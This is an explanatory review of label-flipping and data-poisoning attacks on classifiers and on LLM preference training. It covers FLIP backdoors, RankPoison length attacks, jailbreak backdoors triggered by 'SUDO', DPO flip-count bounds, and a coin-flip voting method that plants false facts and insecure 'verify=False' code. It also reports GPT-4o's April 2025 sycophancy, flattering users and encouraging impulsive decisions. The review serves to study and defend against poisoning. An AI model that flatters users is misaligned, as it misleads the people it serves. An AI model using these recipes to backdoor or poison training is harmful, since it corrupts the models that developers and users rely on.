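*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduces FLIP, a label-flipping attack designed with crowdsourced labelling in mind. The attack makes a model respond to a pattern that appears in none of its training images.

In the first of FLIP's three steps, the attacker trains a model that never leaves their own computer. They give it an ordinary backdoor, using pictures of trucks that carry the trigger and the label "deer", and save its parameters at many points during training.

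Second, the attacker looks for labels that would push a model along the same path when it trains on clean pictures. From a saved point θ, they compare two possible next steps. One leads to θ′, where the backdoored model went after seeing triggered pictures. The other leads to φ′, where the model would go after seeing the clean versions with the attacker's labels. They adjust the labels to minimise

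‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖².

If this mismatch were zero at every step, training on the clean pictures would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. In practice the match is imperfect but close enough to pass on the backdoor.

The second step produces soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, such as 60% deer and 40% truck. An annotator has to pick one class, so in the third step the attacker ranks the pictures by how much the probability of the most likely wrong class exceeds that of the right one, then flips as many labels from the top of the list as the budget allows.

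The table compares FLIP with changing the labels of randomly chosen truck images to "deer". The model is a ResNet-32, a small image classifier, trained on 50,000 images. The trigger is a faint wave pattern across the picture.

| Flips | Share of labels | FLIP: attack success | FLIP: clean accuracy | Random trucks: attack success | Random trucks: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 92.4% | – | – |
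| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 90.7% | 16.2% | 91.0% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 89.9% | 23.0% | 90.0% |
| 5,000 | 10% | – | – | 94.9% | 83.0% |

With 1,000 flips, FLIP succeeds almost every time and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Random flipping needs 5,000 flips to reach a similar success rate. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so by then every truck is labeled "deer", and the model presumably calls trucks deer with or without the trigger.

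The best pictures for FLIP to choose aren't obvious. Jha and colleagues tried flipping the trucks whose pixels most resembled the wave pattern, but this worked about as badly as picking trucks at random. FLIP mostly relabels trucks as deer, but it also involves other classes where the calculation favours them. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) examined a set of 1,500 flips and found that 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 gave the label "deer".

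Dey and Islam's paper, from October 2026, is also a replication. With the wave pattern and 1,500 flips, they measured 99.7% attack success, while clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. The attack also worked on three other pairs of classes, with success rates from 94.4% to 99.4%. For dogs misread as cats, a model trained on correct labels already makes the same mistake on 6.1% of triggered pictures, so the attack doesn't account for the full 94.7% success rate. A second trigger, a small high-contrast patch, succeeded only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original paper. The original used a patch in all four corners and the replication used one, so the lower rate may just be due to the weaker trigger.

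The original experiments also support this. A trigger of three changed pixels reached only 29.9% with 1,500 flips. Results also varied with the dataset. The wave pattern reached about 95% on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, but 57% on Tiny-ImageNet.

In FLIP's main experiments, the attacker has every training picture, knows what kind of model the victim will train, and can change any label. Jha and colleagues then relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Not knowing the model often made little difference. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 still gave 98% success on the larger ResNet-18, though only 63% on a VGG-19 and 40% on a large pretrained model when the victim retrained only its final layer.

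Not knowing the data lowered the success rate more. With 1,500 flips, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time when the attacker had 80% of the images, 74.1% with 40%, and 21.8% with 20%. The last attacker is like an annotator who labels a fifth of the dataset and deliberately gets 15% of those labels wrong, which is far more than most annotators could manage. Computing power is no obstacle, since generating one set of labels can take less than an hour on a single graphics card.

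The attack is stronger if the annotator is an AI system that outputs probabilities instead of a single class. Developers often train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Researchers had thought this safe because an ordinary backdoor in the teacher doesn't pass to the student. In one test, a backdoored teacher responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time and its student 0.2% of the time. But when Jha and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on the probabilities their attack produced, without rounding them to single classes, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and accuracy on clean inputs was 90%.

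A simpler method works when each picture can have several labels, such as "person", "car" and "traffic light". Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, use a combination of objects as the trigger. The attacker finds the training pictures that contain the combination and changes their labels. They might remove "person" from every picture that also shows a car and a traffic light, so that the model learns to overlook people in such scenes. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor*, a short account of the work, also illustrates attacks that make the model report an object that isn't there or mistake one object for another.

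This attack needs no optimisation, and because the trigger occurs naturally, nobody has to add anything to a picture afterwards. It is in effect a slice attack, with the slice defined by what the picture shows. It doesn't carry over well to pictures with a single label, where it amounts to relabelling random trucks as deer, the weak method in the table above.

Changing labels helps even attackers who can also alter images. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), backdoors that leave every label correct need more poisoned items and still succeed less often than those that change labels.

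### What an ordinary annotator would lack

These attacks differ in what they require, and an ordinary annotator has little of it.

| Attack | Knowledge of the other data | Choice of items | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: one prediction | The whole training set | Any item | Its parameters |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi: broad damage | Gradients from the whole batch | Any item in the share they control | Its parameters, in every round |
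| Jagielski and colleagues: one slice | A separate sample of similar data | None; they add their own items | Its type, an assumption they later drop |
| Jha and colleagues: a backdoor | All the pictures, or most of them | Any picture they have | Its type, which helps but isn't essential |
| Chen and colleagues: a backdoor | Little | Pictures that show the chosen combination | Little |

Knowing the rest of the dataset helps an attacker choose which labels to flip, because an item's influence depends on its neighbours. If a message is the only one of its kind, its label may decide how the filter treats similar mail. If the dataset also contains fifty near-copies with correct labels, flipping its label has almost no effect. An annotator who sees only their own queue can't tell which case applies.

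Choosing the items is harder still. On the hate-speech data, reversing one prediction took an average of 49 flips among 9,632 items. An annotator assigned 100 random items would receive, on average, about 0.5 of those 49. They could flip less influential labels instead, but the combined effect would be too small unless the prediction was already close to the threshold. In a large dataset with the same proportions as the seven-item example, a random tenth of the items would carry about a tenth of the positive contributions, or 0.09. Flipping every label in that tenth that contributes positively would lower the score from 0.65 to 0.47, which would not change the prediction.

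Not knowing the model is probably the annotator's smallest handicap. FLIP often still worked when the model changed, and Jagielski and colleagues never gave their attacker the victim's parameters. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could train a substitute model on the items they can see. The annotator also can't check the result and retrain with different flips, as a researcher can, because they submit the labels once and may never see the finished model.

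Slice attacks require the least from an attacker. A specialist who already labels most of the examples on a rare topic can flip nearly all of those labels, so they don't need influence functions to choose which ones.

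## What can a dishonest annotator do to a language model trained on preferences?

Flipping preference labels changes what kind of answer a chatbot favours, because the chatbot writes its own answers and the labels only compare existing ones. With a classifier, by contrast, an attacker can name the wrong answer in advance, because the classifier chooses from a fixed list. In two sets of experiments, flipping at most 5% of the labels made chatbots write noticeably longer answers. Much of the evidence for narrower effects comes from attacks in which the attacker could also write prompts or answers, which most annotators can't do.

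An attacker may have one of three targets:

- a general trait, such as length or tone, which shows in answers on every subject
- the treatment of one topic or entity, such as a company or a politician
- a backdoor, set off by a trigger in the prompt

The pairs already in the dataset limit what an attacker can achieve by flipping labels alone. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so an attacker who wants the model to give longer answers can flip almost any pair in which the shorter one won. Someone promoting a company needs pairs in which one answer mentions it and the other doesn't. An attacker planting a backdoor needs prompts that already contain the trigger, so the trigger can't be a secret code word unless the attacker can also edit the prompts.

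### A general trait: longer answers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot long-winded. Providers often charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so longer answers cost customers more. The team put LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through the full RLHF process, using 330,000 pairs of answers labelled for harmlessness. The attacker could change only the labels.

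Their method, RankPoison, chooses the flips in three steps:

1. Find the pairs in which the shorter answer won. Flipping these rewards length.
2. Score both answers with a reward model trained on correct labels, and keep the pairs with the smallest gap in score, up to 25% of the dataset. Flipping a close call does little damage to the safety training.
3. Among those, flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

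The table compares RankPoison with flipping the same number of labels picked at random from the pairs found in the first step.

| | Correct labels | Random choice | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Answers rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Reward model prefers the safer answer | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

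RankPoison made the answers 36% longer on average. Both the clean and the poisoned model refused to explain how to make a bomb at home, but the clean model's refusal was 46 tokens long and the poisoned model's was 127. The abstract says that the attack doesn't hurt safety, which slightly overstates the result, because the share of harmful answers rose by a third. Without the attack's second step, answers grew to 116 tokens and 16.7% of them were harmful, so the attacker has to choose between a stronger attack and fewer side effects.

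The same approach worked for tone. When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. With 1% of labels flipped, however, RankPoison no longer beat choosing labels at random on length.

Flipping five per cent of 330,000 pairs means 16,500 flips. Annotators on the NVIDIA dataset described earlier made 20 to 30 judgements each on average, so an attack of this size would take between 550 and 825 such people, each flipping every label. RankPoison also has to choose its flips from the whole dataset, so it fits an insider or a database intruder much better than a single hired annotator. The need for a clean reward model is less of an obstacle, because the attack worked about as well when the team replaced that model with a publicly available harm classifier.

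Wu and colleagues studied reward models directly in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2025). Kusaka and colleagues describe an attacker who can only flip labels, in white-box and black-box versions, and report that existing defences gave limited protection.

### One topic or one company

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) promoted a chosen entity by adding text. One of their two datasets was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which has 349,000 training pairs drawn from question-and-answer forums on Reddit. For each prompt they selected, a language model wrote eight answers. The team discarded those that left out the entity or ran too long, and kept one of the rest. They added the resulting pairs to the training data of a reward model built on FLAN-T5 XL. This is data injection, which an annotator who only picks between two answers couldn't do.

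PoisonBench, a benchmark from Fu and colleagues, includes a similar attack that makes a model mention a particular brand or political figure. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, report that the effect in PoisonBench was "log-linear" in the share of poisoned data. They infer that a slight increase in poisoned data can have a disproportionately large effect. If the effect follows the logarithm of the share, that is true only when the share is tiny, because each added poisoned pair has less effect than the one before. Going from 1% to 2%, for example, adds as much as going from 2% to 4%.

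Flipping labels alone could work on a narrow topic if the dataset already contains suitable pairs. Suppose a dataset of 40,000 pairs contains 120 in which exactly one answer recommends a certain accounting product, and honest annotators preferred that answer 60 times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this even split gives the product no advantage in score. If the attacker flips 30 of the losses, the product wins 90 times out of 120, or 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1.

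The next stage of training can magnify that gap. If RLHF reaches its theoretical optimum, the language model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/τ),

where π₀, r and τ mean the same as in the DPO formula. With τ at 0.1, the value Kusaka and colleagues used in their experiments, a gap of 1.1 multiplies the odds of recommending the product by about 59,000. A model that used to recommend it in one answer out of 1,000 would do so in 98% of them.

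Actual training stops well short of this optimum, and a real reward model would partly fit other features of those 120 answers instead of the product, so the true effect would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. But 30 flips are less than 0.1% of the dataset, so targeting a rare topic may take far fewer flips than targeting a general trait. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kusaka and colleagues tested this kind of attack, though doing so would take few resources.

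### Backdoors

Wang and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor by flipping labels alone. They used questions beginning with "How", which were already common in the data, as the trigger and flipped labels only on those questions. The poisoned model's answers were 24% longer than the clean model's on questions with the trigger (80.8 tokens against 65.3), but they were also 14% longer on questions without it (71.1 against 62.3). Harmful answers increased most on questions without the trigger, from 8.5% to 14.3%. The result looks more like a general trait that is stronger on some questions than like a true backdoor.

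The better-known backdoor attacks assume an attacker who can change prompts as well as labels. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024) added a secret word such as "SUDO" to the end of prompts and flipped the labels to mark harmful answers as preferred. Anyone who knew the word could then use it to bypass the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues object that annotators can usually change only the rankings, and that such an unusual word is easy to spot in the data. The first objection doesn't always hold, because people hired to probe a chatbot for weaknesses often write the prompts themselves.

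The lowest figure comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues' study of DPO. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, they produced harmful behaviour by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, particularly with backdoors. That is a tenth of the share in RLHFPoison, but the two attackers may not have had the same powers. Kusaka and colleagues list the study among label-only attacks, whereas *GREAT* (2025) groups it with attacks that combine triggers and flipped labels. The 0.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much data an attacker would need to poison by flipping labels alone.

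*GREAT* uses a trigger made of ordinary language. The poisoned model gives harmful answers when a prompt has violent intent and sounds angry, and behaves normally otherwise. The attacker writes the angry phrases, so the attack involves more than flipping labels. But if a dataset already contained enough angry, violent prompts, an annotator could attempt something similar by flipping the labels on them. Prompts might not have to match the trigger exactly. According to Abbas and colleagues, models in PoisonBench often responded to trigger variations that never appeared in training.

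| Experiment | Target | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Length, exclamation marks, a "How" backdoor | Labels |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Length | Labels |
| Wu and colleagues | A reward model | Labels |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful behaviour, including backdoors | Labels, and apparently triggers |
| Rando and Tramèr | A backdoor that disables safety training | Labels and prompts |
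| *GREAT* | A backdoor triggered by angry, violent prompts | Labels and prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | A chosen entity | Whole answers |
| PoisonBench | Chosen content; worse behaviour after a trigger | More than labels, since both need text that the data may lack |

### How flips add up in DPO

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate how many preference labels an attacker must flip to steer DPO to a chosen result. (They are a different group from Yang, Xu and Yu, who relabelled data to reverse a classifier's predictions.) Their analysis covers log-linear models, in which a fixed program turns each prompt and answer into a list of features, ψ, and training adjusts only the weights, θ, one per feature. The probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ · ψ).

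For a pair in which answer A beat answer B, let v = ψ(A) − ψ(B). Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label:

p = σ(β × v · (θ − θ₀))

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, and β is the DPO constant written as τ above. The pair's contribution to the gradient is then

- with the correct label: −β(1 − p)v
- with the flipped label: +βpv.

The gradients for the correct and flipped labels differ by βv, whatever the value of p. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 1, the correct label pushed with a strength of 0.27 and the flipped label pushed the other way with a strength of 0.73. These strengths always add up to 1, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every stage of training. The attacker can calculate the vector for each flip before training begins.

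Next, the attacker chooses the weights they want the model to end up with, θ*. Let g be the gradient at θ* when all the labels are correct. Training stops where the total gradient is zero, so the attacker must find a set of flips that cancels g:

sum of βv over the flipped pairs = −g.

Yang, Xu and Lai include a penalty for moving far from the starting weights, so the error has only one minimum. Training ends exactly at θ* if the flips cancel g, and within ε/m of θ* if they leave a small remainder ε, where m measures how sharply the error curves.

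This gives a minimum number of flips. The paper assumes that each list of features has length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Therefore

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. With β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 12, the attacker needs at least 12/0.2 = 60 flips. If a remainder of 2 is acceptable, the minimum falls to 50.

Sixty flips would be enough only if every flip vector had the maximum length and pointed in exactly the right direction. A second bound in the paper allows for flips that point in different directions. It uses the largest overlap between any two flip vectors, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel). For the same example, an overlap of 0.81 raises the minimum from 60 to 67, and an overlap of 0.26 raises it to 116. Yang, Xu and Lai measured both of these overlaps in real preference data. If all the vectors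 were at right angles, the attacker would need 3,600 flips.

A small β does not protect the model. It weakens each flip, but it also reduces what the correct labels contribute to g, so much of the effect cancels out.

The size of g also explains why narrow targets should require fewer flipped labels. Apart from the penalty, g comes only from pairs that the target model would rank differently from a model trained on correct labels. Reversing all of the model's preferences involves every pair in the dataset, while changing its preference about one product involves mainly the pairs about that product.

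### Searching for the right flips

Finding the smallest set of flips is hard in general, because the attacker can't flip half a label or flip the same one twice. A model with two features shows the difficulty. Suppose the attacker needs a total shift of (0.30, 0.15) and has three pairs to choose from:

| Pair | Shift if flipped |
|---|---|
| A | (0.20, 0) |
| B | (0.10, 0.15) |
| C | (0.17, 0.09) |

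Flipping A and B gives exactly the right total. But C points almost exactly in the desired direction, so an attacker who picks the flip that looks best at each step starts with C, then adds A, and misses the target by about 27% of the original distance.

Yang, Xu and Lai propose two search methods. The first, BAL-A, treats the possible sums of flips as points on a many-dimensional grid and searches for the point closest to the target, with a penalty for using any flip more than once. It relies on standard algorithms for grid problems and becomes slow as the number of pairs grows. The second, BMP-A, is the greedy approach. It repeatedly picks the flip that best lines up with what remains of the target and subtracts it. As published, its rule doesn't distinguish flips that point towards the target from flips that point directly away from it, so it can choose one that increases the remainder.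 That may be one reason why the remainder sometimes grew in later steps.

The experiments used pairs from the SHP dataset, with features from DistilBERT, a small language model that the team left unchanged. The team chose some labels to flip, calculated how that would change the model, and checked whether two methods, BAL-A and BMP-A, could recover the flips. With 50 pairs and 7 hidden flips, both methods found all 7, BAL-A in 0.7 seconds and BMP-A in about 0.0001 seconds. The team also ran BMP-A on sets of 401 pairs with 10 hidden flips, and it did better when they selected pairs whose vectors overlapped less. Its mathematical guarantee covered only one or two flips on these data.

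This design guarantees that a solution exists, so it doesn't show that an attacker could reach a goal of their own choosing. The results for the trained model are also hard to interpret, because its behaviour stayed close to the target even in runs where the search had found the wrong flips. The paper attributes this to the small number of pairs. In one test, the flip vectors reached a length of 3.47, although β was 1 and the maximum in the theory is 2, so the simple lower bound must be adjusted before it applies to that test.

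A second paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), proposes a defence called Trim-K and tests BMP-A more realistically. In this test, the attacker wants the model to learn the opposite of what it would have learned from correct labels. With 160,000 pairs and 30% of the labels flipped, BMP-A moved the model about seven times as far from one trained on correct labels as random flips did (0.289 against 0.041, on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities).

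Smaller budgets achieved much less. On 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the flips left the following share of g uncancelled:

| Labels flipped | Share of g left |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67–70% |
| 10% | 48–52% |
| 20% | 24–27% |
| 30% | 10–17% |

Completely reversing a model's preferences is about the most ambitious goal an attacker could set, so we can infer little from these figures about how many flips a narrower goal would need. The figures do suggest that flipping a few per cent of labels can't reverse the preferences a model of this kind learns from its training data.

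These models rank ready-made answers using fixed features, rather than writing text. Training a full language model changes the features too, so the effect of a flip depends on the model's current state. The attacker can still calculate the flip vectors at the target weights, but cancelling g there shows only that training could stop at that point, not that it would reach it. The second paper includes a small step toward this case, a neural network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features, where flipping 30% of the labels also cancelled about 90% of g. In RLHF, the shift from a flip is also fixed while a linear reward model is learning, but the calculation doesn't cover the language model's own training afterwards.

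### The same effect with fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues start from an attack that already works and look for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. In their theory, when a linear reward model trains on fixed features, the labels affect the result only through one total per feature, so any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model.

Suppose the only feature is length. Flipping three pairs in which the answers differ by 10 tokens changes the total as much as flipping one pair in which they differ by 30, so the attacker can replace three flips with one. With 3,000 features, the replacement has to match 3,000 totals at once. That is possible only if there are many combinations of pairs to choose from, so the attacker benefits when the dataset has many more pairs than features. When there are fewer pairs than features, usually only one set of labels produces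 each set of totals, and the attacker can't reduce the number of flips. In tests on artificial data, reductions began to appear at around five pairs per feature.

The team applied this to RankPoison attacks that had flipped 5% of the labels to make the model's answers longer. They used linear programming, a standard method for minimising a quantity under fixed constraints, to find a smaller set of flips, and then trained three language models with DPO. In the table, "pairs per feature" is the size of the dataset divided by the number of features the model produces.

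| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Answers longer by: original attack | Answers longer by: cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
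| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. A third dataset had only 3,820 pairs, a fifth of which were held out for testing. On that dataset, every model had more features than training pairs, and the method saved nothing.

The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the increase in length fell by half, far more than the variation between runs could explain. For the two Llama models on the same dataset, the drop was within that variation. Some weakening is expected because the calculation allows fractional flips, which the attacker has to round, and because the theory assumes fixed features, whereas DPO changed the whole model.

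Even the most efficient version of the attack flips thousands of labels. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, the original attack flipped about 8,000 labels and the most efficient version about 5,600. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,900 pairs, the most efficient version flipped about 3,200. The attacker therefore had to flip a smaller share of the labels in the bigger dataset, but a larger number. The attacker also needs access to the entire dataset and a good approximation of the model's features.

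### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse preference poisoning theoretically from the attacker's side. According to Yang, Xu and Lai's summary of the result for data injection, the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. An attacker who needs 1,000 extra pairs to mislead a model trained on 20,000 would need about 10,000 for one trained on 200,000.

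The same limit applies to label flipping. Doubling a dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles g, and therefore the minimum number of flips needed to reach the same target. In both cases the attacker has to corrupt a certain share of the relevant data.

One flip can still have a larger effect than one added pair. In a log-linear model, a flip always shifts the gradient by βv, while an added pair with the same v shifts it by only (1 − p)βv, where p is the probability that the target model gives to the added label. If p is 73%, each added pair has 27% of the effect of a flip, so the minimum of 60 flips in the example above becomes 223 added pairs. But an attacker who adds pairs can write answers that point in exactly the right direction, even if the dataset never mentions the product.

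### Would it work on a current model?

The models in these experiments are small and old. RLHFPoison ran its main tests on LLaMA-7B, from early 2023, and further tests on LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. It lists the lack of larger models as a limitation. In late 2025, Kusaka and colleagues used two Llama 2 models from 2023 and Phi-3.5-mini from 2024, none with more than 13 billion parameters. Yang, Xu and Lai's first paper used features from DistilBERT, which dates from 2019. Nobody appears to have published a label-only attack on the preference training of a current frontier model.

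Theoretical and experimental results conflict on whether larger models are easier to attack. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, when a model's features are fixed, more expressive features never make the same target easier to reach and may make it harder. But Abbas and colleagues cite work by Bowen and colleagues in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more readily than one with 1.5 billion. Abbas and colleagues also trained models on prompts in African American English paired with toxic answers, and the resulting bias was stronger in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. They added these examples to instruction data instead of flipping preferences, so the finding may not apply to label flipping.

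Kusaka and colleagues' results on answer length don't show a consistent effect of model size either. On HH-RLHF, the original attack lengthened answers most for the 13-billion-parameter model and least for Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the order was reversed.

Newer training methods may also reduce the influence of preference labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution, so an annotator has no preference label to flip. Such training can still be poisoned. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data was enough to plant a trigger that bypasses the model's safety training. That attacker has to add new items to the dataset, which requires a different kind of access from an annotator's.

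## Can ordinary users do it with upvotes and downvotes?

In experiments on small models, a user with only chat access could make a model favour a false claim by voting on its answers. The effect was strong when a test offered the false claim as one of two options. It mostly disappeared when the model had to write its own answer, except when the attacker wanted it to produce insecure code.

### How a vote becomes a label

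When a user clicks thumbs up under a chatbot's answer, the software can store the prompt, the answer and the vote together. The vote is then a label, like "spam" or "not spam". A developer can use these records to train a reward model, or use them with a method such as KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. Some products also show two answers side by side and ask which is better, which produces a preference label. Email users also label messages when they click "not spam", and spammers have a reason to fake those clicks.

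Voters have one big advantage over hired annotators: they choose their own items. A user can ask about the same company 200 times in a row. But users can vote only on what the model writes, so if it never makes the false claim, they have nothing to upvote.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to shape its models' behaviour.

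OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward signal based on those votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their votes probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Votes also influenced the decision to launch. Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, and their votes, side-by-side choices and other measures were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

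The episode is good evidence that votes reach training and can help change a model that 500 million people used each week at the time. It is weaker evidence that an attack would work, because nobody was trying to manipulate the model, the votes came from many people who leaned the same way, and the vote signal was only one of several changes. A small group of attackers would have to outweigh everyone else's votes or find a subject on which few other people vote.

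After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and it added pre-launch tests for sycophancy. Neither account mentions screening votes for manipulation. The company still trains on interactions with ChatGPT, according to its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

Filtering feedback is possible but difficult. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied the corrections and complaints that people type during real conversations. They used a language model to select the feedback that should apply to every user who asks the same question, and it kept 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. This filter removes personal preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, but it doesn't test honesty. A false factual claim would probably pass if the model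 judged it to be true.

A developer could also have an AI judge discard feedback it disagrees with, but this would lose much of the feedback's value. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in correct answers and had a model repair them, with and without feedback. They looked at cases where only the repair with feedback worked. When a large model did the repairs, a stronger AI judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but this is less reliable because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on which problems the model had fixed.

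### Getting the model to offer the false answer

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) presents a way around the voter's main limitation. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one sentence for heads and another for tails. In one example, the first sentence falsely describes a "wag" as an animal from the African jungle, and the second describes it as a dog-walking app. The attacker upvotes the first response and downvotes the second. In another version of the attack, the prompt ends with "What is Wag?", so that the model learns to connect the false answer with the question an ordinary user would ask.

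Some simple arithmetic shows why a coin flip works well. Suppose the model can give only two answers, and gives the false one with probability p. An upvote on the false answer pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so upvoting something the model already says every time teaches it nothing. But the attacker can cast that vote in only a fraction p of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

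p × (1 − p),

which is largest when p is 0.5. At p = 0.01, it is about 4% of the maximum.

Models told to flip a coin don't give the false answer exactly half the time, but they come close enough for the attack to work. In a conference poster, Hillel and colleagues report false-answer rates of 43% for GPT-5, 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 68% for Zephyr-7B. Even at 68%, the average push from the votes is 87% of the maximum. The team did not train GPT-5 on the votes, so its figure shows only that a much stronger model will follow the prompt.

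In practice, the attack injects new data with a false label attached, rather than only flipping the label on existing data. Yang, Xu and Lai assume an attacker who is limited to a fixed dataset and can't generate new comparisons. A user who writes the prompt, however, creates a new training item and controls most of the answer by dictating both sentences.

### What the votes changed

In the main experiments, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 (10%) simulated the attacker's votes, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ratings on general prompts. The researchers also checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B.

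| Attacker's aim | When the test offers the false answer as an option | When the model writes its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Chosen 51% of the time with the coin flip alone and 65% with the question added, up from 5% | Mostly absent |
| Fake financial news | Chosen up to 86.7% of the time | Mostly absent |
| Code that skips a security check | Also succeeded | Present in 60% of answers |

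The two kinds of test probably give such different results because the multiple-choice test resembles the attack. In both, the model is given a true sentence and a false one and has to pick. The votes may have trained it to pick the false sentence from a pair without training it to produce that sentence when someone asks what a wag is.

A comparison with a more powerful attacker supports this explanation. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers to the ordinary question directly into the training data, without a coin flip, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Training on votes can therefore teach a model a false fact, but the attack is much less effective when the falsehood has to carry over from the coin-flip prompt to the ordinary question.

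More data helped the attack a little. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of open-ended answers contained the false claim. Hillel and colleagues report lower figures for large volumes of data in their poster, 11% for the invented animals and 8% for the fake news. This is not much of a threat to a real product, since an attacker who supplies half of all the votes still fails five times out of six.

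The result for code is more worrying. The attacker asked for a program that contacts a website and told the model to include the setting "verify=False" if the coin came up heads. This setting turns off the check that the program is talking to the real site and not an impostor. After training, the model included it in 60% of the programs it wrote in open-ended tests. The setting may have spread more easily than the invented facts because it is a small addition to an answer the model would have written anyway. The team tested only this flaw, so other kinds of insecure code might be harder or easier to plant.

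The size of the effect also depended on the training method. *LLM Hypnosis* states in its abstract that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, but they were far smaller under DPO. KTO is the natural choice for single upvotes and downvotes, while DPO needs pairs of responses, so a product's exposure may depend on which kind of feedback it collects. The study did not test the arrangement OpenAI described, in which votes are one of several reward signals during reinforcement learning.

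The evidence is also narrow, covering two invented animals, four false news stories and one coding flaw, all on small models. The researchers created the vote records themselves and did not attack a live service. They acknowledge that companies may already have filters that would stop the attack.

One person could collect the votes in a few days, unless rate limits or account checks got in the way. Getting 200 false answers to upvote takes about 295 attempts at Zephyr's rate of 68%, and about 465 at GPT-5's rate of 43%.

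### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Two hundred votes are 10% of a dataset of 2,000 but only 0.02% of a dataset of a million. A popular chatbot's size therefore protects it only if an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the votes rather than the number.
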